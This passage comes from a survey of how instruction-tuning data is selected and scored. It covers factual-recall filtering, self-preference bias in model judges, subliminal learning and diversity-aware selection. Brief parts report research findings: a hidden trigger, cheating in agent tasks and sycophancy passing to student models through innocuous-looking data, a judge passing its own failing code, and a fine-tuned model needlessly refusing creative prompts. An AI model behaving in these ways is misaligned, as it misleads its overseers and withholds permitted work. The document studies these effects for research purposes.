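FLAME's method did not improve results here, though it did in the original experiments with a much larger model. A pretrained model's own answers contain mistakes, and training on them can reinforce those mistakes. UNIT-cut reduced unsupported claims by about a third and lost almost none of the supported ones, the best trade-off in the table. Recall Rewrite produced the most reliable biographies, but the model refused half of the requests and stated half as many supported facts.

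Becker and colleagues then varied the share of known claims in Recall Rewrite's answers and kept the prompts and the 302 refusals in the training data fixed. With only known claims, the model refused 214 of the 500 biographies, and 51.8% of its claims were supported. With half the training claims known, it refused 13, and 39.5% were supported. With none known, it refused 4, and 39.1% were supported. The same refusals had little effect unless the other examples stayed within what the model knew. One likely reason is that when the other examples contain only familiar facts, the model can learn to refuse when facts are unfamiliar. If some of them assert unfamiliar facts, it can't learn this rule.

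The Recall Rewrite model was also cautious when it didn't need to be. It refused 30 of the 541 prompts in IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and most of those were creative-writing tasks. Its average score on four general benchmarks was 68.9, close to the 69.8 of the model trained on unchanged answers.

A claim can be familiar to a model and still be false. If the pretrained model consistently says that bread goes stale by drying out, a recall test would keep that explanation and remove the correct one about starch. A recall test therefore can't replace fact-checking, and a developer who uses both still has to decide what to do with true claims that the model doesn't know. Developers also have to recompute familiarity scores for every new pretrained model, whereas they can reuse a judge's grades. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model answers to categorise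 one dataset.

### Keeping the facts but marking the doubt

Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers in the Unknown half of a mixed dataset with "I don't know", the bluntest way to mark uncertainty. With early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered 36% of all questions correctly and 22% wrongly, compared with 43% and 57% for the model trained on the original answers. Training for 50 passes no longer reduced its accuracy on the questions it answered.

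For long answers, Wu and colleagues left the text unchanged and added a "reflection" at the end listing the claims the pretrained model was unsure about. Apart from the reflection, helpfulness and truthfulness did not change significantly. The fine-tuned models learned to list claims with high uncertainty scores, with a balanced accuracy of about 70% in the best settings (chance is 50%). For false claims, their balanced accuracy was only 50.5% to 54.7%. Wu and colleagues calculated that even a perfect ranking by their uncertainty score would reach only about 62%, so the score is the main limitation.

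Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, put the doubt into the loss. They rate the factual risk of each sentence in the training answer. For each token in a factual phrase, they add a penalty to the ordinary loss:

penalty = risk · (− log(1 − p))

Here p is the probability the model gives to the token in the training answer. The second factor is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 2.30 when p is 0.9, so the penalty mostly affects confident predictions of doubtful facts. It applies only where the token is already the model's top choice and would remain so after the correction. The method improved several models' results on factual tests. A stronger penalty reduced general ability, so the paper recommends a light one.

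Some developers already include such examples. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) states that adding data that encourages hedging, refusals and attribution to the supplied text improved factuality without lowering other scores. It gives no figures for this comparison.

### Familiar facts at the end

Dang and colleagues changed the order of the examples instead of their content. In their method, KnownPatch, they trained a model on unfamiliar facts about their invented people, then on familiar ones, which made up the last 5%, 10% or 20% of the data. They trained a second model on the same examples in shuffled order and a third only on familiar facts.

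Even at 5%, the model trained on the familiar facts last clearly did better than the one trained on shuffled data. At 20%, it nearly matched the model trained only on familiar facts, and did slightly better than that model on real questions from Wikidata. Training on familiar facts last also helped with types of fact that the late examples didn't cover, so it did more than reinforce the particular facts in those examples.

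Dang and colleagues attribute the effect to attention. After training on unfamiliar facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name when answering, and the late examples restored that weight. Penalising changes in the attention layers' outputs during training reduced the errors, which suggests that attention is part of the cause.

KnownPatch takes much less work than rewriting every answer, since the developer only needs to find a modest number of facts the model already knows. But its experiments used short questions, mostly about invented people, and the data before the late examples was entirely unfamiliar to the model. In ordinary instruction data, most claims are familiar. Recall Rewrite classified 79.4% of the factual claims in OpenAssistant's answers as known to Qwen3-4B, so the late examples would have less damage to repair.

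## Do the scores favour answers written by models over answers written by people?

Instruction data usually mixes answers by people with answers by models, so weighting also decides how much an assistant copies from each. The formula for the induced target works for whole groups of authors:

new share of a source = old share × the source's average weight / the pool's average weight

Suppose people wrote 60% of a pool and models wrote 40%, and a judge's scores give the human answers an average weight of 0.4 and the model answers 0.8. The pool's average weight is 0.56, so weighting reduces the human share to 43% and raises the model share to 57%. If the model answers are better, the developer wanted this shift. It is a bias only if the judge overrates them, and checking that requires a second measure of quality, usually ratings from human readers.

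### Model judges against human readers

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI AI Bias*, tested whether models favour products described by a model. They took human-written advertisements for 109 products, had GPT-4 reduce each to a list of features, and had a model write a new advertisement from the list. A model then compared the two advertisements, in both orders, and recommended one. Research assistants also chose between them, without knowing which a model had written.

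A later version of the study had five models both write texts and choose between them. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, recomputed its results from the published counts. All five models preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human ones, choosing them 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. For GPT-3.5's descriptions, the figures were 55% to 76% for models and 29% for people. The result for scientific abstracts is less clear because, in the 2024 version, people also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, by 60% to 32%, so the models' preference may have been justified.

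Żatuchin then tested whether each model favoured its own writing. A model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, given how often the models overall chose its text and how often it chose model-written text in general. The confidence interval ran from −0.8 to 4.6, and the test had a 97% chance of detecting a five-point effect. These models, all from 2024 or earlier, favoured model-written text but showed no clear preference for their own.

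Scoring stories is closer to grading answers than choosing a product is. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and a model judge scored stories written by people and by models on 11 aspects of creativity. People found the two sets of stories much alike, and rated the model stories significantly higher on only two aspects. The model judge gave every model story a perfect score on several aspects, including originality, and gave the human stories lower and more varied scores. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that model reviewers also preferred research papers written by models, even though those papers were shorter than the human ones, so a preference for length can't be the whole explanation.

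Scores don't always favour text written by models. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a model rewrote human documents and a model judge graded how relevant each version was to a search query. The rewritten versions did not get higher grades than the originals. Relevance depends mostly on content, so style may affect these grades less than it affects grades for creativity.

### Judges grading their own work

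A model may give its own answers high marks because they are good, as *Play Favorites* (2025) warns. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tries to control for this by comparing only answers of similar quality. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers, and the researchers paired answers whose average grades differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each model then judged the pairs that included its own answers, with each pair shown in both orders. The table gives the share of pairs in which a model picked its own answer both times, and how often it picked a given answer both times when neither was its own.

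| Judge | Picked its own answer | Baseline for other models' answers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74% | 43% | +31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 34% | +23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57% | 42% | +15 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 37% | 34% | +4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12% | 27% | −15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 42% | −23 |

Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed almost no difference. But the baseline doesn't account for how much other judges like the same answers. If every judge likes LongCat's style, part of its 31 points comes from the shared taste that Żatuchin found.

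*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does make that correction, by comparing how often a judge picks text from its own family of models with how often other judges pick the same text. The differences were small, at +3.8 points for Gemma, +2.6 for Llama and −2.8 for Qwen. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) also held the answer's family fixed, across 9,312 judgements by older open-weight models. Judges from all four families favoured answers from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

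A model's bias towards its own answers is more serious when it hides errors than when it reflects taste. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) had 12 models judge whether programs would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. GPT-5's verdicts were right 97% of the time, but it was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code by unrelated models. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.0 for Gemma 3 27B. One likely reason, which the experiment doesn't test, is that a model that misreads a problem when solving it will misread it again when grading.

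### The case for familiarity

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) propose in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges favour text they find predictable. They used conversations in which people had compared answers from two models. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the rival's.

To look for a cause of self-preference, Wataoka and colleagues sorted pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a model finds a text. Most of the six open-weight judges they tested chose the more predictable answer more often, and four leaned that way more strongly than people did. Most judges did this about equally whether or not the predictable answer was their own. Self-preference would then be a side effect of preferring predictable text, because a model usually finds its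 own text most predictable. Models trained on similar data probably also find each other's text predictable, which would explain a shared preference for it. But Wataoka and colleagues could not measure perplexity for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest bias, so the explanation is an inference for that judge.

Later results suggest that familiarity is only part of the cause. Awuni and colleagues found that accounting for the probability the judge assigned to each answer reduced the family effect by 61%. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity.

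Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each picked a set of constraints for a story from a shared list, then graded one another's picks. With no prose to recognise, self-preference disappeared. Labelling a set as the judge's own work raised its score whether or not the label was true, and labelling it as another's work lowered the score. A developer who wants comparable grades should therefore leave the author's name out of the grading prompt.

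### Human and model answers scored side by side

The limited evidence from instruction data shows no consistent advantage for models. In the grades that Li and colleagues collected while developing SCAR, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B answered open-ended prompts about as well as people did, while the smaller Llama 2 13B scored slightly lower. In coding, GPT-3.5 matched the human answers and the other models scored lower.

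Judges can still give low scores to answers that a dataset treats as correct. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had five models grade the reference answers of five multilingual datasets from 1 to 5, where each should have earned a 5. The averages ranged from 3.07 for summaries graded by GPT-4o to 4.86 for short answers taken from a text. A cut-off of 4.5 would have discarded many of these reference answers.

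Rewriting can raise a score without adding information. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that a quality classifier gave web documents an average score of 3.28 and a model's rephrased versions 4.26. These were pretraining documents. The gap is probably larger than ordinary rewriting would produce, because the developers had trained the rephrasing model to raise a quality score.

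The share of a source's answers that passes a cut-off depends on the spread of their scores as well as the average. Suppose human and model scores follow bell curves with the same average, but the human scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the model scores 0.5. A strict cut-off, one point above the average, keeps 16% of the human answers and 2% of the model ones, so it favours the source with more varied scores. A lenient cut-off, one point below the average, keeps 84% and 98%, so it favours the more consistent source.

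This changes if the judge gives most of one source's answers the top grade. In the creativity study, a filter that kept only stories with a perfect score for originality would have kept every model-written story and removed some of the human-written ones.

### Weighting a source or an example

A developer can score each answer, or give everything from one source the same weight, as the Bielik team and OpenChat did. A source's average score estimates how skilled its demonstrators are, and averaging over many answers removes most of the judge's random error. The two kinds of information can also be combined. If the judge's errors are random and everything follows a bell curve, the best estimate of an answer's quality is

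estimate = source average + λ · (score − source average)

Here λ is the variance of true quality within the source, divided by that variance plus the variance of the judge's errors. If the standard deviation is 0.5 for true quality and 1 for the errors, λ is 0.2. With a judge this noisy, the estimate depends more on the source's average than on the answer's own score. An answer that scores 5 from a source averaging 3 has an estimated quality of 3.4, while one that scores 4 from a source averaging 4.5 has an estimated quality of 4.4.

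A single average misleads when a source is good at only some tasks. Suppose volunteers average 4.5 on letters of condolence and 2.5 on algebra, and a model averages 3.5 and 4.5. With equal numbers of each task, the volunteers average 3.5 overall and the model 4.0, so weights based on these averages favour the model even on letters, where the volunteers score higher. Separate averages for each source and task avoid this, but each is based on fewer answers. A dataset's name is also a poor guide to who wrote it, since OpenAssistant has more than 13,500 authors.

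Averaging scores by source doesn't remove a judge's bias. If a judge marks down all human prose by half a point, the average for a human source will also be half a point too low. Weights based on that average apply the error even to human answers that the judge scored highly. Bielik's developers avoided this by setting the weights themselves.

### What a score of the text can't detect

Some of what a student learns from a teacher is invisible in the answers. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they named subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that look unrelated to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

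1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists by ordinary SFT, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

The original experiments found the effect when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when they were trained from different random starting points. A quality judge reading the lists would have no reason to give any of them a low score.

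Later papers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of new ones. Transfer was strongest with an intermediate number of new parameters and disappeared when they trained the whole model instead. It also depended on the surrounding prompt. One student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher named wolves 50% of the time with the system prompt it had seen in training, and 13% of the time with an empty one. The untrained model did so 9% of the time. A reply, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, argues that the number of new parameters doesn't matter given the right learning rate and enough data.

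Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activations in a roughly constant direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student built from the same model can best reproduce those numbers by learning the same shift, and so it also learns to love cats. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote, the trait almost stopped transferring. Shifting a model in its own direction for a trait reliably helped it predict text it had written under the instruction, but helped less reliably with another model's text. This would explain why the effect rarely crosses between models.

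It can cross, though usually much more weakly. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many small students on filtered numbers and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control did:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
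| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

They also found transfer when they trained all the parameters, contrary to Nief and colleagues. Their strongest results between different models often required training the student long enough to damage its general language ability.

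In one test, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same overall frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in the smaller models and 5% to 36% in the larger ones. So the signal can lie partly in the statistics of the whole dataset, where inspecting single examples would not reveal it.

Selecting data can create such a signal as well as pass one on. For example, students became sycophantic after training on a selected part of ordinary preference data. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues introduced this selection method in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026). When they scored the data with an instruction to reply in Spanish, a student trained on the top-scoring part replied in Spanish, though the data contained no Spanish. They expect the method to work less well on SFT data, which tends to be less diverse.

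The traits in these experiments are mostly trivial, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a hidden trigger and a tendency to cheat in an agent task also transferred, and that the effect is sensitive to the exact setup. The risk is probably greatest when a developer uses one fine-tuned version of a model to write training data for another. Recording which model wrote each answer would at least identify those cases, which scoring the text can't do.

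### Drifting towards one teacher

If one model writes most of the answers and a judge with similar preferences scores them, the assistant trained on them should come to write like that model. There is some evidence for each step, but none of these experiments ran the whole cycle, so the outcome is an inference. The drift could grow large over repeated rounds. Suppose the judge gives answers in that model's style twice the average weight of the others, and each new assistant writes the next pool of answers with the mix of styles it has learned. A style that starts at 50% of the pool would then reach 67% after one round, 80% after two and 89% after three.

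The teacher's mistakes may spread in a similar way. Suppose 10% of its answers are wrong, and the filter keeps all the correct ones. If an unrelated judge passes 1% of the wrong answers, about 0.1% of the kept data is wrong. If the teacher grades its own answers and passes 20% of the wrong ones, about 2.2% is wrong. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. Fact-checks by other models, like those the Jais 3 team added for its Arabic data, can catch false claims, but they leave the author's style unchanged.

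## Does keeping only the best-rated examples cost variety?

Ranking examples one at a time can't protect variety, because each example is scored without regard to the others. If a pool contains three versions of the same request for a polite business email, a judge will give them nearly the same grade, and a cut-off will keep or drop all three. Whole kinds of task can also score low. One-line factual answers lose marks for depth, plain requests lose marks for complexity, and examples in one language score lower if the judge grades that language more strictly.

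Suppose a developer has a budget of four examples and this pool of ten:

| Topic | Scores |
|---|---|
| Business emails | 4.9, 4.8, 4.8, 4.7, 4.0 |
| Recipes | 4.5, 4.3, 3.9 |
| Short factual questions | 4.2, 3.6 |

The four highest-scoring examples are all emails, and the first three are near-duplicates. Training on only these four leaves out recipes and factual questions, although the best of each scored above 4.

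### Choosing a set instead of ranking examples

DEITA has the simplest remedy. It goes through the examples from the highest combined score to the lowest and skips any whose embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of an example already selected. Liu and colleagues call this measure a distance, but if it were one, the rule would keep near-duplicates and skip unusual examples, so it must be a similarity.

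In the example, suppose the similarity is 0.95 between the near-duplicate emails, 0.8 between other examples on the same topic, and 0 between examples on different topics. DEITA's rule takes the email rated 4.9, skips the next two, and then takes the email rated 4.7 and two recipes. The rule removes repetition but doesn't ensure that every topic is covered, so the factual questions are still left out.

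Another approach ranks examples only within clusters. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups instructions into 1,000 clusters by embedding and gives each cluster a share of the budget proportional to its size. Within each cluster, it keeps the instructions for which the model's own sampled answers differ most. In the example, the quotas round to two emails, one recipe and one factual question. This covers every topic, but the two emails are near-duplicates.

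QDIT puts quality and coverage into one objective. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, measure how well a subset A covers the pool with the facility-location function:

coverage(A) = Σ over v in the pool of [ highest similarity between v and any example in A ]

Planners use the same function to place warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. QDIT builds the subset step by step, each time adding the example a with the highest value of

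(1 − α) · (rise in coverage from adding a) + α · quality(a)

The weight α sets the balance between score and coverage, from coverage alone at α = 0 to score alone at α = 1. In the example, the first email raises coverage by 4.5, because it also represents the other four. A second near-duplicate raises it by only 0.05. With α = 0.7, the third pick is a factual question, whose value of 0.3 · 1.8 + 0.7 · 4.2 = 3.48 beats the next email's 3.38. With α = 0.9, no factual question is selected.

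| Rule | Emails | Recipes | Factual questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4.80 |
| DEITA's similarity rule | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4.60 |
| Best in each cluster | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4.60 |
| QDIT, α = 0.9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4.75 |
| QDIT, α = 0.7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4.60 |

The similarity rule and the cluster rule reach the same average score, yet one of them leaves out a whole topic.

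QDIT compares embeddings of the instructions, but other methods define variety differently. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MIG*, use tags. A tagging model labels each example with topics and skills, and the example adds its quality score to the total of every tag it carries. In simplified form, the value of a subset is

value = Σ over tags of (total quality on that tag)^0.8

Because of the exponent, each further example on the same tag adds less. The first example of quality 5 on a tag adds 3.62, the second adds 2.69 and the tenth adds 1.85. An example of quality 3 on an unused tag adds 2.41, so the method picks it over the tenth quality-5 example but not over the second. Closely related tags share credit, so two names for one topic don't count as two topics. Without this sharing, the average benchmark score fell from 55.3 to 52.6.

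*The Best of Both Worlds* (Wu, Vu and colleagues, 2024) presents GraphFilter, which builds a bipartite graph linking each instruction to the one-, two- and three-word phrases in it. GraphFilter multiplies each example's IFD score by the total weight of its phrases, with rarer phrases weighing more, and picks the example with the highest product. It then deletes that example's phrases from the graph, so they add nothing to the scores of later examples.

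### Covering concepts learned from the data

Tagging a large pool is slow. MIG took about 37 hours to select from Tulu 3, an open set of 939,000 chat, maths and coding examples from the Allen Institute for AI, and 28 of those hours went to tagging. H-MSAE, from Cui and colleagues, took about seven hours because it replaces tags with concepts that a small network learns.

Qwen3-8B first turns each conversation into 4,096 numbers. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild its input from a few active features, then re-expresses them with at most 64 of 16,384 features. Each feature serves as a concept. The concepts come in three levels from broad to fine, and an example that activates a fine concept also earns credit for the broader ones that usually appear with it. Leaving out small constants and the weight of each level, the objective is

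value = Σ over concepts of (Σ over selected examples of quality weight · activation)^0.85

The quality weight is the square root of the example's score from DEITA's quality scorer, relative to the pool's average. Length caps, which favour longer examples, then limit which examples the method can select.

Cui and colleagues used H-MSAE to select 50,000 Tulu 3 examples and compared it with random sampling, IFD, DEITA, QDIT, MIG and three other selectors. They used six tests with answers a program could check and three chat tests graded by a judge model. H-MSAE had the highest overall average on every model they tried. The table gives its lead, in points, over a random subset of the same size, based on single training runs.

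| Base model | Objective tests | Judge-graded tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | +1.67 | +4.29 |
| Qwen3 4B | +1.00 | +4.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | +4.51 | +4.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.53 | +4.57 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.48 | +4.77 |

The lead on judge-graded tests is steady, while the lead on objective tests is small or negative except on Qwen3 8B, where it is 4.5 points. That exception looks like a bad run of the random baseline, whose model scored 66.7 on MMLU while every other selector's model scored above 77. MMLU and school maths together account for 4.2 of the 4.5 points.

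Cui and colleagues compared H-MSAE with MIG on four of the models, repeating training with three random seeds. H-MSAE scored 0.6 to 1.6 points higher overall. The difference was 1.2 to 2.2 points on the judge-graded tests and −0.2 to +0.9 on the objective ones, so the larger gain on judge-graded tests also appears with repeated runs.

The gap could mean that a small, well-chosen set teaches a model to converse but gives it too little training in maths and code. Results for Llama 3.1 8B support this. The model scored 7.4 points higher on the objective tests when trained on all 939,000 examples than when trained on H-MSAE's subset, but 3.9 points lower on the judge-graded ones. The gap could also mean that the selection matches the judge's preferences, since the DEITA scorer was trained on ChatGPT's grades and judges often favour longer answers.

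A control experiment on Qwen3 4B helps separate the causes. Cui and colleagues applied H-MSAE's length caps to both random selection and selection by quality score, with three seeds each. The first row has no caps and is a single run.

| Selection | Objective tests | Judge-graded tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random, no length caps | 76.35 | 34.73 |
| Random, with length caps | 75.06 ± 1.19 | 38.22 ± 0.17 |
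| Highest quality, with length caps | 76.41 ± 0.28 | 39.86 ± 0.66 |
| H-MSAE | 77.62 ± 0.20 | 40.11 ± 0.08 |

Selecting more long examples, without using quality scores, raised the judge-graded score by 3.5 points. Selecting by quality added another 1.6. Also selecting for concept coverage added only 0.25 points, which is within the noise, but it raised the objective score by 1.2. On this model, most of the judge-graded gain over random sampling came from length, and variety helped mainly on tests with checkable answers.

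### Skills that an average hides

A model can improve on average while getting worse at some tasks, so Bukharin and colleagues reported results on the hardest tenth of the test prompts as well as on all of them. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on subsets of five pools, and Claude 2 compared each resulting model's answers with those of a model trained on all of Alpaca. A score of 1 means the two models did equally well, and a higher score means the model trained on the subset won more often. Each cell gives the score on all prompts, then on the hardest tenth.

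| Pool | Random | Quality only | QDIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 1.14, 1.07 | 1.22, 1.18 | 1.23, 1.28 |
| LMSYS Chat | 1.11, 1.06 | 1.20, 1.05 | 1.22, 1.15 |
| Mixture of three sets | 0.90, 0.94 | 0.96, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.97 |
| Alpaca | 0.93, 0.93 | 0.92, 0.87 | 1.03, 0.92 |
| Dolly | 0.64, 0.63 | 0.71, 0.68 | 0.74, 0.74 |

On LMSYS Chat, selecting by quality clearly beat random selection overall but not on the hardest tenth of prompts. QDIT did better on those prompts than selecting by quality alone in four of the five pools, though on Alpaca it only matched random selection. The hardest tenth contains few prompts, and the scores have no error bars.

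One test prompt asked for help making a short video. The closest training example in QDIT's subset was a request for a short video about nutrition, while the closest in the quality-only subset was unrelated to videos. The QDIT model suggested ideas, and the other model repeated the user's requirements.

Benchmarks with fixed answers show the same kind of loss. On UltraChat, selecting by quality instead of at random raised the MMLU score from 32.1 to 35.4 but lowered the score on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, from 26.2 to 17.0. The average over six benchmarks changed by less than a point. QDIT scored 36.1 on MMLU and 26.7 on DROP. Selecting by quality also lowered DROP scores on Alpaca, but not on LMSYS Chat or the mixture.

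Chen and colleagues found a similar loss in a pool of 300,000 conversations. On school maths, a model trained on a random 6,000 of them scored 32.1%, compared with 31.5% for MIG's selection, 27.7% for DEITA's and 20.9% for that of CaR, a method that ranks within clusters. Chen and colleagues suspect that DEITA's scores and tag counts favour long conversations with several turns, while maths and coding examples usually have one turn. DEITA does add up the scores of each turn.

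Some apparent losses of skill may come from unstable training. Chen and colleagues reported that Mistral 7B scored 11.6% on a coding test after training on DEITA's subset of Tulu 3 and 9.2% after training on CaR's, against 42.1% for a random subset. When Cui and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same base model, pool and budget, the model scored 38.4% with DEITA's subset and 48.2% with CaR's. One run on one test can't establish that a selection rule destroyed a skill.

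### When quality helps more than coverage

The benefit of selecting by quality depends heavily on the pool. Liu and colleagues tested quality selection and the similarity rule separately on two pools, selecting 6,000 examples each time. The stronger pool combined data used to train strong assistants of the time, and the weaker one combined sets such as Alpaca and FLAN. In the stronger pool, quality selection raised the MT-Bench score from 5.84 to 6.19, and the similarity rule raised it from 5.82 to 6.17. In the weaker pool, quality selection raised it from 4.93 to 5.67, and the similarity rule raised it from 4.34 to 4.68. Quality selection therefore gained about as much as the similarity rule in the stronger pool and about twice as much in the weaker one, where there was more to remove. These figures are rough, because the weaker pool's two random baselines differ by 0.59, more than the similarity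 rule's whole gain there.

The number of examples selected also matters. Wu and colleagues selected from 300,000 examples that Llama 3 70B had written. Selecting by IFD did better than selecting for a variety of tags with 1,000 or 5,000 examples, but worse with larger subsets. They suggest that each bad example does more harm in a small subset, while a large subset selected by score repeats the patterns the scorer prefers. Bukharin and colleagues found that QDIT gained most with small subsets, but QDIT also uses a quality score.

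With 10,000 examples and Llama 3 8B, GraphFilter's two parts, the IFD quality score and phrase variety, contributed about equally. The model's average score was 45.6 with neither, 46.8 with IFD alone, 46.6 with phrase variety alone and 48.0 with both. Of the four quality scores Wu and colleagues combined with phrase variety, only IFD improved on phrase variety alone. The combinations with perplexity, a reward model and DEITA's score reached only 46.4 to 46.7.

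The GraphFilter results also suggest that variety should come from the prompts. When GraphFilter counted phrases in the answers instead of the prompts, the average fell to 44.7, below the 45.5 from random selection. This fits the SCAR experiments, in which models learned more easily from answers in a uniform style.

These results don't transfer reliably between pools or settings. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) tested selecting 500 to 10,000 examples for particular target tasks. Taking the closest match to each target example in turn worked best for small selections, while matching the whole distribution of targets worked better for large ones. Neither pattern appeared consistently with a different pool. In Li and colleagues' cluster-based method, the number of clusters mattered more than most choices of scorer. On a pool of 52,000 examples, 1,000 clusters gave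 an average of 50.9, but 200 gave 45.2 and 2,000 gave 45.9, both slightly below random selection at 46.1.

Han and Huang's in-context method worked best with its variety rules, but even without them it beat training on all the data.

### Measures of variety disagree

A subset can be varied by one measure and repetitive by another, depending on whether examples are compared by embeddings, tags, phrases or concepts. In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) built 53 training sets of 10,000 examples with different selection rules, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each, and compared 11 measures of variety with the models' chat scores. Each measure tended to give higher scores to sets selected by a rule of the same kind.

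Measures of vocabulary barely distinguished good sets from bad ones. Measures based on the distance between examples overrated sets full of outliers and underrated sets that represented the pool well, while measures of how well a subset represents the pool did the reverse. Yang and colleagues propose a measure that compares each example mostly with its nearest neighbours and gives small differences more weight in crowded areas such as maths and code. Its correlation with performance across 53 sets was 0.97, though some sets contained many deliberate duplicates, which probably made a high correlation easier to reach. The best selection rule also changed with the base model. Selecting examples from across clusters worked best for Llama, and repeatedly choosing the example farthest from those already selected worked best for Qwen2.5 7B.

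In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) measure the variety of what examples teach by computing each example's gradient with a small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, and estimating how many distinct directions the gradients cover. The score ranges from 1 for a set of identical examples to n for a set of n completely unrelated ones. Across subsets of equal size and similar quality, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.90 with performance on unfamiliar maths tests, compared with 0.75 for the same calculation on embeddings. A varied set of 10,000 problems often beat a less varied set of 100,000, but size mattered more on tests that resembled the training problems.

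To see why the two measures differ, Jung and colleagues generated two sets of maths problems. They built the first from 10,000 seed problems and only 100 personas, such as a nurse or a pilot, whose circumstances supply the story, and the second from 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas. The second set scored higher on the embedding measure of variety, at 24.5 against 22.0 for samples of 10,000, because its stories covered more subjects. The first set scored higher on the gradient measure, at 63.2 against 51.9, because its solutions used more kinds of reasoning. The model trained on the first set scored 54.8 on unfamiliar tests, compared with 38.2 for the model trained on the second.

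Cui and colleagues measured variety with effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions a subset's embeddings spread over. H-MSAE's subset had an effective rank of 158, a random subset 156, DEITA's 150 and MIG's 149. The random subset ranked above DEITA's and MIG's because random sampling preserves the pool's existing variety.

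## Do selected subsets beat random ones?

Random sampling preserves a pool's variety, so selecting by score helps only if the gain in quality outweighs any loss of variety. To test this, researchers typically select a fixed number of examples from a data pool by score, then fine-tune one copy of a pretrained model on them and another on a random subset of the same size. They compare the two models on tests with checkable answers, such as school maths, and on chat prompts where a model judge grades the replies.

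Quite often, though, the comparison is with a model trained on the whole pool. Han and Huang, for instance, fine-tuned on 10% of each pool and had GPT-4.1-mini compare the replies with those of the full-data model, showing each pair in both orders. Their winning score is

(wins − losses) / number of prompts + 1

so a draw scores 1, and 45 wins against 30 losses on 100 prompts score 1.15. A subset can win this contest even if its scores were worthless. Li and colleagues, who rank examples by how much a model's own answers diverge, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 examples from each of three pools. Random subsets beat the full pool every time, by 0.7 to 2.7 points. Only a random baseline can separate the benefit of choosing well from the benefit of training on less.

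*Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also includes control models trained on the longest examples, on examples of medium difficulty, and on the lowest-scoring examples. If training on the lowest-scoring examples produces as good a model as training on the highest-scoring ones, the score doesn't help identify better training data.

### Four strategies on four small pools

In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) tested over 60 configurations with LLaMA 7B. Their pools were Alpaca, Evol-Instruct, a version of FLAN cut to 88,000 examples, and Dolly, which has 15,000 examples written by Databricks employees. They selected 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples by AlpaGasus's grades, IFD, DEITA's method or answer length, and trained on three random subsets for comparison.

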